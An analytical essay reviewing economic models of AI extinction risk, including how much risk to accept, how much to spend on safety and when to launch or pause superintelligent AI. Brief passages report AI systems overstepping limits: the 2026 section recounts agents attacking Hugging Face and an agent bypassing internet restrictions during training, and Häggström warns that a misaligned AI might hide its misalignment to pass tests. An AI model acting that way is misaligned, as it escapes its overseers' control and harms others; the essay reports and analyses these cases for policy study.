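### A tenth of the people, or a one-in-ten chance of everyone

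Jones cautions that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. This caveat matters more when the cutoffs are this high. A 29 per cent extinction risk is then equivalent to the certain death of 2.3 billion of today's 8 billion people in exchange for longer and richer lives for the other 5.7 billion and their descendants, which few people would support.

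The main argument for treating the two alike is that selfish people would all be indifferent between them, because their own chance of dying is the same either way. A planner who preferred one would overrule the whole population. The certain deaths could even be considered worse, because they would leave billions of people in mourning and divide the population into winners and victims, while extinction would treat everyone equally. Some of the horror at the exchange may also come from imagining a government choosing whom to kill, which does not apply to a shared gamble.

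However, survivors can have children, so the population might recover. Jones's model rules this out by fixing the birth rate as a share of the population. If 10 per cent of people die, the population is therefore 10 per cent smaller at every later date. If that gap instead closed by 2 per cent a year, with consumption per person held constant, the certain deaths would reduce all future well-being by 5 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent, and by 2.2 per cent at a rate of 0.55 per cent. The extinction gamble would reduce expected future well-being by 10 per cent at either rate, making it two to five times as bad.

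But this does not lower Jones's cutoffs. They already include all the future well-being that extinction would destroy, so allowing for recovery makes the certain deaths less bad without making extinction worse. The cutoffs would fall only if extinction also destroyed something that the sum of well-being leaves out. Growiec and Prettner suggest human history and heritage as examples, but they also say these may matter only for what they offer to living people.

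People who care about their descendants would mind extinction more than selfish people would. They would also gain less from a longer life, because their children would otherwise have enjoyed some of those years in their place. A planner acting for them would therefore be more cautious than one acting for selfish people, even if both groups accepted the same risks in their own jobs.

### Medicine without the dangerous AI

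Jones's planner must choose between AI that brings both the risk and longer lives, and a future in which the death rate stays at 1 per cent forever. But the medical uses of AI he mentions, such as protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, already existed in 2023, when he considered superhuman intelligence only a possibility. Bostrom also thinks treatments for ageing could come from specialised AI or ordinary research.

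Years of life should count in favour of taking the risk only if people could not get them more safely. The next table again uses Jones's main example, with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 per cent, and an AI that immediately halves the death rate.

| Death rate if the world turns down the risky AI | p* |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 29% |
| Falls to 0.75% at once | 18% |
| Falls to 0.5% after 20 years | 12% |
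| Falls to 0.5% at once | 4.3% |

If safer research could halve the death rate within 20 years, the cutoff would fall by more than half from its original level. The risky AI probably wouldn't halve the death rate at once either, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If it took 20 years to do so and safer research achieved nothing, the cutoff would be 23 per cent.

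If reversing ageing required a superhuman AI, much of the case for taking the risk would remain. But the world would lose the chance of longer lives altogether only if it rejected the AI permanently. If it waited until the AI was safer, the people who died in the meantime would miss out.

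## How much to spend on making AI safer

In Jones's earlier model, the planner could only accept or reject the risky AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that people will develop AI regardless, and asks how much they should spend to lower its one-off extinction risk.

### When another dollar stops being worthwhile

Society has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. The extinction risk p(x) falls as spending rises. If people survive, their future well-being is worth W today. The best level of spending is the one that makes total well-being as high as possible:

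u(c) + [1 − p(x)] × W

One more dollar for safety costs u′(c), the well-being that a dollar of consumption would have brought. It lowers the risk by −p′(x), which is worth −p′(x)W. Society should keep spending until the two are equal. Multiplying both by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives Jones's condition:

x/c = ε × p × L

Here ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

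Jones divides the usual $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 to get an L of about 180. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent over the next two decades, and thinks it plausible that ε is at least 0.01. Safety spending should then be at least 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent of consumption.

### Jones's full results

The effect of money on risk should depend on how much society has already spent, but the rough case treats ε as a fixed number. In the full model, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, and half of that cannot be removed. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would halve it again. Society has ten years to spend before the risk arrives. Risk aversion γ is 2, the discount rate is 1 per cent a year, and the model gives no weight to future generations.

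With these numbers, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety in each of the ten years. The table shows how this share changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
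| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of a life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

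The last case adds as many future people as are alive today. Jones values each of their lives at twice the life of an average American now, because a newborn has about twice as many years left as a 40-year-old.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. On average across the simulations, society should spend 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It should spend at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them and nothing in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4 per cent and lowers the share with no spending to 15 per cent. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the average is 20.7 per cent and the share with no spending is 13 per cent.

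### Ten years of spending against one year's consumption

These results are far too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Once he allows for discounting and for people being ten years older when the risk arrives, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so a 1 per cent risk is an expected loss of 1.2 years. Society would therefore spend more than the entire expected loss to remove a third of it.

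The error comes from mixing units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold. A check in dollars gives the same answer. In Jones's slides for an August 2025 talk, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. For 340 million Americans, that means 850,000 fewer expected deaths, worth $8.5 trillion at $10 million each, while a year's GDP is about $31 trillion.

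With matching units, the best level of spending at the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best level is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where spending a few per cent of GDP is still worthwhile. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

Large budgets become worthwhile again if the risk is higher. Jones's equation depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so his results hold for risks ten times as high as he states. With matching units, society should start spending when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, and should spend 2.7 per cent of GDP a year at a risk of 3 per cent, 8.3 per cent at a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. The median estimate in some surveys of AI researchers is 5 or 10 per cent, so large budgets may still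 be right for someone who believes those surveys.

The rough case also shrinks, to a total of 1.8 per cent of one year's consumption. Spread over ten years, this is 0.18 per cent, or about $56 billion for the United States, each year.

A result from computer security limits how far better safety research could raise these figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The limit also holds for Jones's curve. At the baseline, money can remove half of the risk. That half amounts to an expected loss of 0.6 years of consumption, so society should spend at most 0.22 years' worth, or 2.2 per cent of consumption a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

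Risk aversion affects the best safety budget much less than it affects the decision to adopt AI. At a 10 per cent risk, lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 raises the best budget only from 15.8 to 19.3 per cent of GDP. This is reassuring, because the evidence on γ is weak. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari points out that estimates of how the value of life rises with income suggest a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8.

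Estimates of the risk matter far more, and Lashkari doubts that a single number can represent them. He suggests a planner who dislikes not knowing the odds and so prepares for the worst plausible estimate. If the plausible range ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent, this planner would spend 15.8 per cent of GDP, while one who trusted the lowest estimate would spend nothing. On the other hand, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. If the chance that such an AI would do harm were only 50 per cent, a 10 per cent risk would become 5 per cent, and spending would fall from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP.

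### What Americans gave up for Covid-19

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans. The country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice to make it safer may be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but it cannot support spending 4 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. At the pandemic's ratio of lost output to deaths, avoiding a 1 per cent risk would be worth 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years. The 0.3 per cent also measures the deaths that happened despite the precautions. To judge what people gained from the lost output, we would need to know how many more would have died without those precautions.

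Jones admits that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 per cent of them. That calculation relies on the value of a statistical life, so it isn't independent evidence for using that value here.

Covid precautions also benefited the people who took them. *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper by the economist Judith Chevalier, notes that people who stayed at home lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Money spent on preventing extinction protects people everywhere, whether they paid or not. The pandemic was also already killing people when they changed their behaviour. Lashkari thinks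 climate change may be a closer parallel, and puts current US spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

### What the money would have to achieve

If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $1 billion on a project is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million, and spending $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least one in 34,000. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the $100 billion project would need to eliminate about 1/340 of that risk.

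Jones's slides describe spending $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, as easy to justify. That depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. On his baseline curve, $100 billion would remove only about one 900th of a 1 per cent risk, too little to justify the spending. In the rough case, the first dollars are extremely effective. If ε stays at 0.01, raising yearly spending from $1.5 billion to $56 billion would lower the risk by about 3.6 per cent of its original level. Over ten years, this would cost about $550 billion and save lives worth $1.2 trillion.

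Neither version is based on data. Jones chose an effectiveness of one half for the curve and called an ε of 0.01 plausible. Researchers cannot observe how often humanity goes extinct with and without a safety programme. They can measure, for example, whether a technique makes today's models deceive people less often, but they would still have to guess how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

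Present spending is also hard to establish. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at roughly $1–2 billion a year in the United States but gives no source. That would be around 0.005 per cent of GDP. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending should be over 1,000 times higher, but it summarises Jones's uncorrected shares. The corrected rough case of $56 billion is 28 to 56 times the $1–2 billion estimate.

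Any total for safety spending depends on what counts as safety. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Lashkari observes that most proposals for lowering the risk would affect how companies develop AI, so Jones's clear division between developing AI and making it safe may not exist in practice.

If each safety researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, $100 billion a year would pay for 100,000 of them. Training that many would take years, and until then much of a sudden increase in spending would probably go into higher salaries for the same people. Computing power is easier to buy in bulk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses. In Gan's model, safety research uses the same computing power that makes AI more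 capable, so a larger safety budget would also slow progress.

Slowing AI development may be the main way to spend on safety. In *I think we will be ok*, a blog post about the conference where Jones presented his paper, Gans writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If so, the cost would be mostly forgone output, as it was during the pandemic, and it would be easy to spend 1 per cent of GDP. Jones also mentions concentrating on narrower AI for uses such as medical research.

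### Who would pay

Chevalier looks at what governments have done about another threat to everyone, asteroids. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending has halved the risk from asteroids, saving an expected 4,000 or so American lives over ten years. This implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone who is ten years older when the risk arrives.

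Her figure is probably somewhat low because it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. If we count only asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation, the same spending implies about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below the official value.

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but doubts that it will. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging small probabilities. The second explanation fits a survey she cites, in which 60 per cent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. Judging whether a government spends enough on AI safety is even harder, because nobody can calculate AI risk the way astronomers calculate asteroid risk from orbits.

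Countries can also leave the expense to others. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States, but $50 million to a country of 5 million people that puts the same value on a life. If the project cost $1 billion, the smaller country would not pay for it alone. Chevalier adds that countries with more to gain from fast growth might respond to American restraint by taking more risks.

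AI companies face similar incentives. Jones told Dave Gilson, in a 2026 article for Stanford's business school, that each company keeps racing because it reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research, which would at least make the companies that create the risk help pay to reduce it.

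A government might also care about people abroad, whom extinction would kill too. The forum post adds this concern to Jones's model, using foreign aid budgets to estimate how much countries will pay to save foreigners. This raises the best safety budget from Jones's rough 1.8 per cent of GDP to 4 per cent. Both figures have the same problem with units, but comparing them suggests that even modest concern for foreigners could double what a country should spend.

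### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones without calculating an ideal level of spending. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next 100 years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion. An American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

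At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of $34 trillion to the United States, so a programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth $34 billion. Shulman and Thornley's suggestions for pandemics include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and safer laboratories. A government can compare the cost of each with the deaths it would prevent, without having to know what would happen if it spent a year's GDP.

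The argument can hold even if the estimates are inaccurate. A vaccine programme estimated to be worth ten times its cost would still be worthwhile if the true risk were a fifth of the estimate. But AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative. They also acknowledge that the danger may come mainly after the next decade, which would reduce the immediate benefits.

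They want governments to fund everything that passes this test, and expect that to reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. The exceptions are projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Governments should spend only as much on those as present citizens are willing to pay.

### More than one catastrophe

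Judging whether each project is worthwhile on its own works only when the projects are small. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this method can fail when preventing each catastrophe would use a large share of the economy's resources.

In their example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. People consume 1 today, and at the later date they would consume 1 if both were prevented or a quarter if neither was. Risk aversion is 2 and there is no discounting, so welfare is the sum of −1/c at the two dates, where c is consumption. People would give up 40 per cent of their consumption at both dates to prevent one of the catastrophes. Suppose preventing each costs 35 per cent.

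| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. People who have already paid for the first project are poorer, so paying for the second hurts them more. They would give up 60 per cent of consumption to prevent both catastrophes, not 80. The sacrifices that Growiec and Prettner calculate can't simply be added together either, since nobody could give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption twice to remove two separate dangers.

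Even dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which the first is the best one to prevent if only one can be prevented, but the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

The main model covers catastrophes that make people poorer. In that model, people will pay more to prevent one catastrophe if they also face another, because they would suffer more from a further loss if they were already poorer. The result reverses when both catastrophes would cause extinction. If there is a 5 per cent chance that nuclear war will kill everyone anyway, saving people from AI is worth 5 per cent less.

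How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the budget. Spending 8 per cent of GDP on each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war would take 24 per cent in total. With γ at 2, losing another dollar would then hurt 73 per cent more than it does today. At 0.18 per cent each, it would hurt only about 1 per cent more, and governments could safely consider the three risks separately.

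## Whether to delay AI or speed it up

Even if people are bound to develop a risky AI, they may be able to choose when to launch it. A delay gives researchers time to make the AI safer but also postpones its benefits. The world should wait another year if the fall in extinction risk, multiplied by the value of the future with AI, is greater than the welfare lost by waiting.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

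In a simple example that ignores ordinary growth for now, utility is 6 a year without AI and 7 with it, the net discount rate is 2 per cent, and launching today carries a one-off extinction risk of 5 per cent. A future with AI has a present value of 7/0.02, or 350, so a 95 per cent chance of it is worth 332.5. Delaying the launch by a year reduces that value by 2 per cent, or 6.65, but people still have a utility of 6 during the year, so the net loss is 0.65. Delay is better if a year of safety work lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.65/350, or about 0.2 percentage points.

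If AI also halved death rates, as in Jones's main example, the future with AI would be worth 467. A year's delay would then lose 2.9, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to make up for the loss.

This difference can determine whether delay is worthwhile. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year removes about 0.5 percentage points. Without the longer lives, the world should wait about seven and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 2.3 per cent, but with them it should launch AI at once.

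Ordinary growth makes a delay easier to justify, because people get richer in the meantime. With risk aversion of 2, growth of 2 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, and no change in death rates, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points. Delay is harder to justify if AI would reduce other dangers. If nuclear war and pandemics carried an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year that AI would eliminate, the reduction required in the first example would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

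### Why faster growth might be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner rewrote with Trammell, centers on such dangers. If a technology that could destroy humanity already exists, halting progress does not make people safe, because they still face its risk every year.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster growth can lower the total risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology and by making them richer, so that they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first, as technology becomes more dangerous, and later falls as safety spending catches up. In Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, we live in a "time of perils", when we can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use.

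A simplified example shows how this works. Let A be the level of technology, set at 1 today, and let x be the share of output that people consume, with the rest going to safety. The yearly extinction risk is

h = 0.0001 × A × x²

Doubling the level of technology, A, doubles the risk, while halving the share consumed, x, cuts it by three-quarters. Risk aversion is 2, and the planner values the future at 300 throughout. The planner spends on safety until another unit of spending would reduce well-being by as much as it protects, which happens when x³ = 1/(0.06A²). If this gives an x above 1, the planner spends nothing on safety.

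| Technology, as a multiple of today's | Share of output consumed | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.010% |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.040% |
| 8 | 64% | 5.1 | 0.033% |
| 32 | 25% | 8.1 | 0.021% |
| 256 | 6% | 16 | 0.010% |

If technology grows at 2 per cent a year, the chance that humanity ever goes extinct is 7.4 per cent. At 4 per cent growth it is 3.8 per cent, because humanity spends half as long at each level of technology. If technology stopped at today's level, the chance of extinction would reach 9.5 per cent after 1,000 years and keep rising.

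### When speeding up makes things worse

The argument depends on people paying for safety. In the example, they spend 36 per cent of output on it once technology is eight times as advanced as today, and 75 per cent when it is 32 times as advanced. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest that governments spend far less on preventing extinction than the official value of life would justify. If people in the example spent nothing, the chance of extinction would reach one half after about 250 years at 2 per cent growth, and after 140 years at 4 per cent.

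Safety spending must also be effective enough. If the risk rose with the cube of A, it would keep rising even if the planner spent the optimal amount on safety. Risk aversion must be above 1 too. With log utility (risk aversion of exactly 1), extra consumption keeps more of its value as people get richer, and the yearly risk in the example would level off instead of falling.

The third condition concerns the source of the risk. Faster growth helps if people face a risk for every year they live with a technology, but not if the risk comes from introducing it. Ten inventions that each carry a 1 per cent risk give a total risk of 9.6 per cent, whether they arrive over ten years or a hundred. If haste doubled each risk, the total would be 18 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that speeding up can increase the total risk if policy is bad enough or if acceleration adds enough danger.

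Superintelligent AI may well be such a case. Much of its risk could come from the launch, and the research that would make it safer may take years no matter how rich people are. General economic growth could therefore make humanity safer even if an earlier launch of superintelligent AI did not.

### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his 2026 working paper, he asks what launch date would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside. His first model compares only life expectancies. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligent AI and 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

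(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73, and rounding. He gets the 1,400 years by assuming that AI gives everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, and that this rate does not rise with age. The exact figure hardly matters, since even 400 years would put the limit at 90 per cent.

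Three other assumptions matter much more. The first is that AI stops ageing. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The second is that people who turn down AI never get longer lives any other way. The third is that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first extra year. If the value of extra years levelled off, so that the first 40 provided 63 per cent of the most that any number of years could provide, the limit would be 37 per cent. Bostrom wrote in a reply on the LessWrong forum that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

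His later models add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion about the length of life. The next table shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, calculated from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% |
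| The same, with risk aversion of 0.26 about length of life | 61% |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only 33. The risk aversion of 0.26 comes from studies of how people value extra years within a normal lifespan. No one knows whether it also applies to lives of many centuries, or whether Jones's figure applies to extreme wealth.

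### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, waiting at first lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year, which is worth 29.5 years of life to the average person. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the model, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of 28 years per person, or 27 after subtracting the year people live while waiting. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, so the best delay is eight months.

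The next table gives the best delay when the initial risk is 50 per cent. Each later column adds one more assumption.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | never launch | none | none |
| 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
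| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Without discounting, the delay is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast research soon finishes most of the work and very slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the later centuries. But if life after the launch is twice as good, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. In the 10 per cent row, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent then shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

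The risk at launch can still be very high. In the last column, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the planner launches when the risk is 20.6 per cent, which is equivalent to more than 1.6 billion expected deaths.

### Too many deaths in the early years

These delays are too short, because the model overestimates how many people would die during them. It converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a 2.5 per cent chance of death every year at every age, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than he assumes.

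With the actual death rate, the best delay in the first example rises from eight months to about ten years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to between 6 and 7 per cent.

### Why the pause should come late

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. An initial risk of 20 per cent falls to 14 per cent after 3.6 months and to 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. Waiting another year would remove only half a percentage point, so the best time to launch is at 1.3 years.

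This result is more robust than the delays in the simpler model. With the actual death rate, the best pause is still 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 per cent, though longer if it is 50 per cent.

More controversially, speeding up before the pause can be the best plan in the same model. Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, the initial risk is again 20 per cent, and research would remove 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. If the planner could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The launch would come four and a half years earlier than if the planner kept to the normal schedule and then paused for nine months, but the risk would be 10.5 per cent instead of 9.4. At present death rates, about 280 million people would die in those four and a half years. The extra risk is equivalent to about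 85 million deaths.

The comparison favours speed only if extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive. It also assumes that safety research would work just as well after a rush as after five years of preparation. If researchers needed those years to develop their methods, rushing would lose some of the rapid progress the plan relies on.

Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, with an average of 50. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at the time. A pass at the start would lower the average estimate to 20 per cent, and a failure would raise it to 80. The planner should therefore base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

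Real tests may be much less informative. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligent AI might hide its misalignment or its abilities. If the most dangerous systems could recognise a test and pass it, repeated passes would be falsely reassuring.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date for the average person may suit few actual people. In the first example, waiting is initially worth 29.5 years of life. An 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying this year would lose about 66 years by waiting, so should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that AI would give everyone, so would lose nothing from a year's delay unless AI would also make life better.

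Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich countries but still have fewer years left to live. The argument works only if the treatments reach the worse off.

Bostrom rejects the objection that extra years matter less to people over 70 than to the young because people over 70 have already had a full life. He thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but almost no evidence of what they would risk for another thousand years.

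### What Bostrom's critics reject

Most of the criticism is about what the models leave out. Häggström objects that they ignore future generations and measure people's well-being instead of their preferences. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, adds that earlier generations using the same reasoning would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

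Bostrom replied that he considers this view worth studying as part of a larger account of what matters, but does not endorse it as a complete one. He also argued that governments care little about people in the distant future, and not much more about foreigners alive today. Some people would want a later launch for their children's sake, but others would want an earlier one for their parents.

Voters could care about extinction even if governments may spend little on future people, and even slight concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at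 launch is about 6 per cent.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligent AI. The patient in the surgery comparison can refuse, but a few people would make the decision about AI for everyone, including the healthy 20-year-old who gains little from haste. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that an analysis of the risks and benefits can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a launch could pass his test even if most people had refused it.

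Other participants question the model's assumptions about outcomes. One is that everyone gets the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. Another is that death is the worst outcome, when AI might leave people in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk would be 49 per cent.

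The planner launches once the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety research brings that level closer. A participant suggests that if the model recommends a three-year wait now, it will recommend the same wait next year, and so on forever. The delay could go on indefinitely only if research stalled or the people in charge kept changing their minds.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some AI companies slowed down, mostly after accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

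On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Amodei had sounded different earlier in the year in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström criticised for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option.

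Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The company stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

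Governments have been less willing to slow down. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so it cannot hold a company to a slower pace, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks the next day.

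### What each position assumes

A short pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly. By the launch-date rule, a two-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about one in 14,000, or one in 4,200 if AI would also halve death rates. These figures assume that the pause delays the whole launch by two weeks and that no rival takes the lead.

OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. This resembles Bostrom's model with safety tests, in which evidence determines how long to wait. OpenAI also restricted the use of its existing models, which addresses a danger in Gan's model, where systems already in use can cause a catastrophe during a pause. But OpenAI judges its own evidence and would bear only part of the harm from a mistake.

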